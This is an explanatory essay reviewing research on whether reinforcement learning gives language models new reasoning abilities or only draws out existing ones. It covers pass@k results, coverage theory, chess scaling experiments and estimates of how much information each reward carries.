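*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that reinforcement learning adds little new reasoning. It measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k attempts.

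Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@14 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 51% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far better at the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts.

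Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
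| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The results were similar for larger Qwen models, a Llama model, programming problems and questions about images. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model could solve 23 with repeated attempts, while a version trained with reinforcement learning could solve 19 of those 23 and no others.

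A model could solve an AIME problem by luck, because the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the model could guess without working, which left 18, and the curves still crossed. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. Of six clear cases, five included at least one sound chain of reasoning. The sample is small, but the programming results support the finding, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

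The trained model probably falls behind the base model because it uses fewer approaches. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the loss in problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can eliminate the one approach that sometimes worked.

It is less clear that the base model "can" solve a problem it gets right once in 256 attempts. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts it could produce any proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic limit. But someone who can't check answers can't tell which of the 256 is right, so the rise from 10% to 28% on new problems matters much more to them than the fall from 69% to 64%.

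### Small changes with large effects

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examines the sources of this improvement by comparing 20 publicly released models with their starting models. It divides the change in each score into three parts: finishing an answer before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. On physics and mathematics problems, the third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing within it. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed only 3.5% of these apparent breakthroughs.

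The starting models in that study could already write long chains of thought, often because they had learned from a stronger model's solutions. So the study shows that more reinforcement learning does little to widen the range of problems such models can solve, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to a plain next-token predictor.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started from a plain base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens, and the mixture scored 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2%.

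The base model could evidently write nearly all of a correct solution if something else made a few of the choices, which fits Yue and colleagues' view. But sampling that favours the base model's more likely answers gave no consistent improvement on AIME, so those choices weren't simply the ones it already preferred. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so it is possible to keep most of the benefit and lose less variety.

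### Problems the starting model never solved

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a longer run, called ProRL, that improved results on puzzles the base model was bad at. But in Yue and colleagues' own run, pass@256 kept falling as training went on, and Yang found that some models, including a later version of ProRL, could solve few problems that their base models couldn't.

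Sun and colleagues' own experiment is stronger evidence. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by coloured tape, so no training text could contain solutions. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't improve the model, because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which produced a few complete solutions, and switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

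In separate experiments on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the trained models handled harder versions and some combinations of skills they had learned separately, but they did badly when a problem needed a different kind of approach.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used a task in which they could check every step their model wrote. They trained a small transformer to predict chains of simple replacements on strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the usual step-by-step solution was too long for this limit, and the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned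 to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a".

These problems were hard only because of the token limit, so part of the gain resembles what Yang counts as finishing. Still, the combined steps were new to the model and weren't just memorised strings. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained to simplify logic circuits. It correctly used a shortcut it had neither seen nor needed in training in seven of the nine circuits where the researchers tested this.

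In the same study, next-token training on the model's own successful attempts helped faster at first than reinforcement learning, but then levelled off. A successful attempt can include invalid steps, and a model that learns to predict the whole attempt copies those too. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast. After a model had learned two ways of transforming a string, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one after the other in combinations it hadn't seen, while next-token training on the same data did not.

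Other experiments have been less successful at teaching models to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models progress from two-part problems to longer chains, but it had no effect unless the models had first seen worked examples with two parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.

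Reinforcement learning also brings gains at large k on more practical work. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion weights to write formal specifications of what programs do. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. So the starting model doesn't always overtake the trained one as k grows, though it did in the tests by Yue and colleagues.

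Reinforcement learning can also extend what a model can solve when it is combined with a few solutions from a teacher. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of their ability, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

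### Coverage

In all these experiments, reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed now and then. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a mathematical requirement on pretraining. Take an answer at random from the kind of text the model is meant to predict, and compare its true probability with the probability the model gives it. For a chosen number N,

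coverage failure = P(true probability ÷ model's probability ≥ N)

A low value means that the model seldom underestimates an answer's probability by more than a factor of N, so roughly N attempts are usually enough to find a good one. The average logarithm of the same ratio is the loss gap for whole answers. This gap can be small even when the model is badly wrong on a few kinds of problem.

Suppose that every problem has one right answer, which the true distribution always gives. Model A assigns the right answer a probability of 0.5 on every problem. Model B assigns it 0.99 on 95% of problems and 0.001 on the other 5%, the rare ones.

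| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer (nats) | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| pass@1 | 50% | 94% |
| Coverage failure at N = 100 | 0% | 5% |
| pass@100 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Chance of a success in 8 attempts at a rare problem | 99.6% | 0.8% |

Model B has about half the loss of Model A and looks much better on an ordinary test. But reinforcement learning could quickly teach Model A the rare problems, while Model B would almost never produce a successful attempt to learn from. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore leave a developer with one that can't learn the rare problems.

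The average loss can also exaggerate how often a model fails. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 examples don't include it. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives it zero probability and has an infinite expected loss, although it fails on only 0.1% of cases.

Chen and colleagues prove that coverage failure is at most the loss gap for the whole answer divided by ln(N/e). This bound is weak for long answers. With a gap of 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a gap of 10 nats, and the bound is uninformative unless N is above about 60,000. But their main theorem shows that next-token training can achieve good coverage with less data than it needs for a low loss on whole answers. In one of their experiments, though, coverage sometimes got worse late in training while the loss was still improving.

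The theory assumes that good answers already have a reasonable probability in the text. That is plausible for exam problems but not for a theorem nobody has proved. The theory does fit the results of a controlled study from Carnegie Mellon University. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models could carry their reasoning over to rare contexts only if pretraining had included at least a little text about those contexts.

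### Chess from the first game to the last reward

Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times is too expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They first trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the moves in human games, from a collection of 54 billion tokens. They then trained the models on worked examples in which possible continuations of the game served as a chain of thought. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move was right.

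Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a model's loss on human games was a very good guide to how well it would solve puzzles after reinforcement learning. With a lot of reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between the two was −0.99. They summarised the results in a formula:

puzzle score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log10(computing power for reinforcement learning ÷ a reference amount)

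Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore adds a fixed amount, g, to the score. Pretraining on more games raised both the starting score and g, so those models also improved faster.

This is consistent with the released models that have equal losses and very different scores, because the formula has two terms and developers gave those models different amounts of reinforcement learning. The chess models were also well suited to this test, because both the loss and the puzzles were about chess, whereas a loss averaged over all kinds of text should be a weaker guide to any one skill. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights, trained mostly on mathematical text, but they tested only one size.

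For a model with 20 million weights, the best share of computing power to give reinforcement learning rose from 5% on small budgets to 32% on larger ones. Starting reinforcement learning early didn't make up for a poor predictor. It did little to improve the larger models' pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and more pretraining was often a better use of the computing power.

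Shen and colleagues could also see how reinforcement learning changed the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that was already the most likely. This explains why pass@1 can rise while pass@16 stays flat. Sampling could already find some of the promoted moves before reinforcement learning, since a move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts.

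### Less than one bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning also gives a model much less information per token than pretraining does. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information that the model couldn't have predicted. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit, however long the attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, as was typical for early reasoning models, pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token. If it takes a million tokens, the ratio is at least 3 million.

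A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, when the model solves the problem half the time. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, the reward carries 0.08 bits on average. Rewards are therefore a very inefficient way to teach arbitrary facts. Reading a person's birthday gives a model 8.5 bits, while guessing it and being told whether the guess was right gives about 0.03 bits.

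Ord points out that these are only upper limits, that partial credit can raise them, and that some information is more valuable than the rest. Much of what pretraining teaches doesn't help with any given task. The chess results suggest how large this difference in value can be. At the best split of computing power between the two stages, moving a little from one to the other doesn't change the score. So the last unit used on rewards improved the score as much as the last unit used on predicting games, even though it provided far less information. Chess attempts are short, however, and the comparison would be less favourable to reinforcement learning for tasks that take a million tokens.

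The extra computing power needed to expand reinforcement learning depends on how much of it a developer already does. If it uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. If the chess formula holds more widely, both increases improve the score by the same amount. The early gains therefore took little extra computing power, and later ones should take far more unless developers find better methods.

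Ord suspects that reinforcement learning gives depth in the areas where developers apply it, but not the breadth that came from pretraining on every subject people write about. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the claim about depth, since proofs are long and a program can check them, but they are little evidence about breadth.

### Drawing out or teaching

Reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve in practice before, by making it more reliable at steps it had already learned from prediction. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and at each one the base model has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises each chance to 95%, the model will solve it about 36% of the time. Saying that training only "drew out" the solution would be misleading, even though prediction had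 taught the model every step.

This also shows how reinforcement learning can make progress on problems that at first give no reward. A model can improve at individual steps on shorter problems, where it sometimes succeeds, until it starts to solve the longer ones. On Sun and colleagues' puzzles, partial credit similarly let the model learn before it could solve a whole puzzle.

The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities in short training runs on familiar mathematics, and teaches new ones in experiments where researchers arranged a path to the first success. Even in those experiments, the model learned the component skills through prediction. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned to combine replacements only if its pretraining text included several in a row. The same number scattered through the text wasn't enough.

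So reinforcement learning depends on a good predictor, but the finished system's success doesn't show that prediction alone would have produced the same result. In the two direct comparisons, by Yuan and colleagues and by Abdulsalam and colleagues, further next-token training achieved less than training with rewards. Both comparisons used small, artificial tasks, and nearly all the pass@k studies used models with 32 billion weights or fewer.
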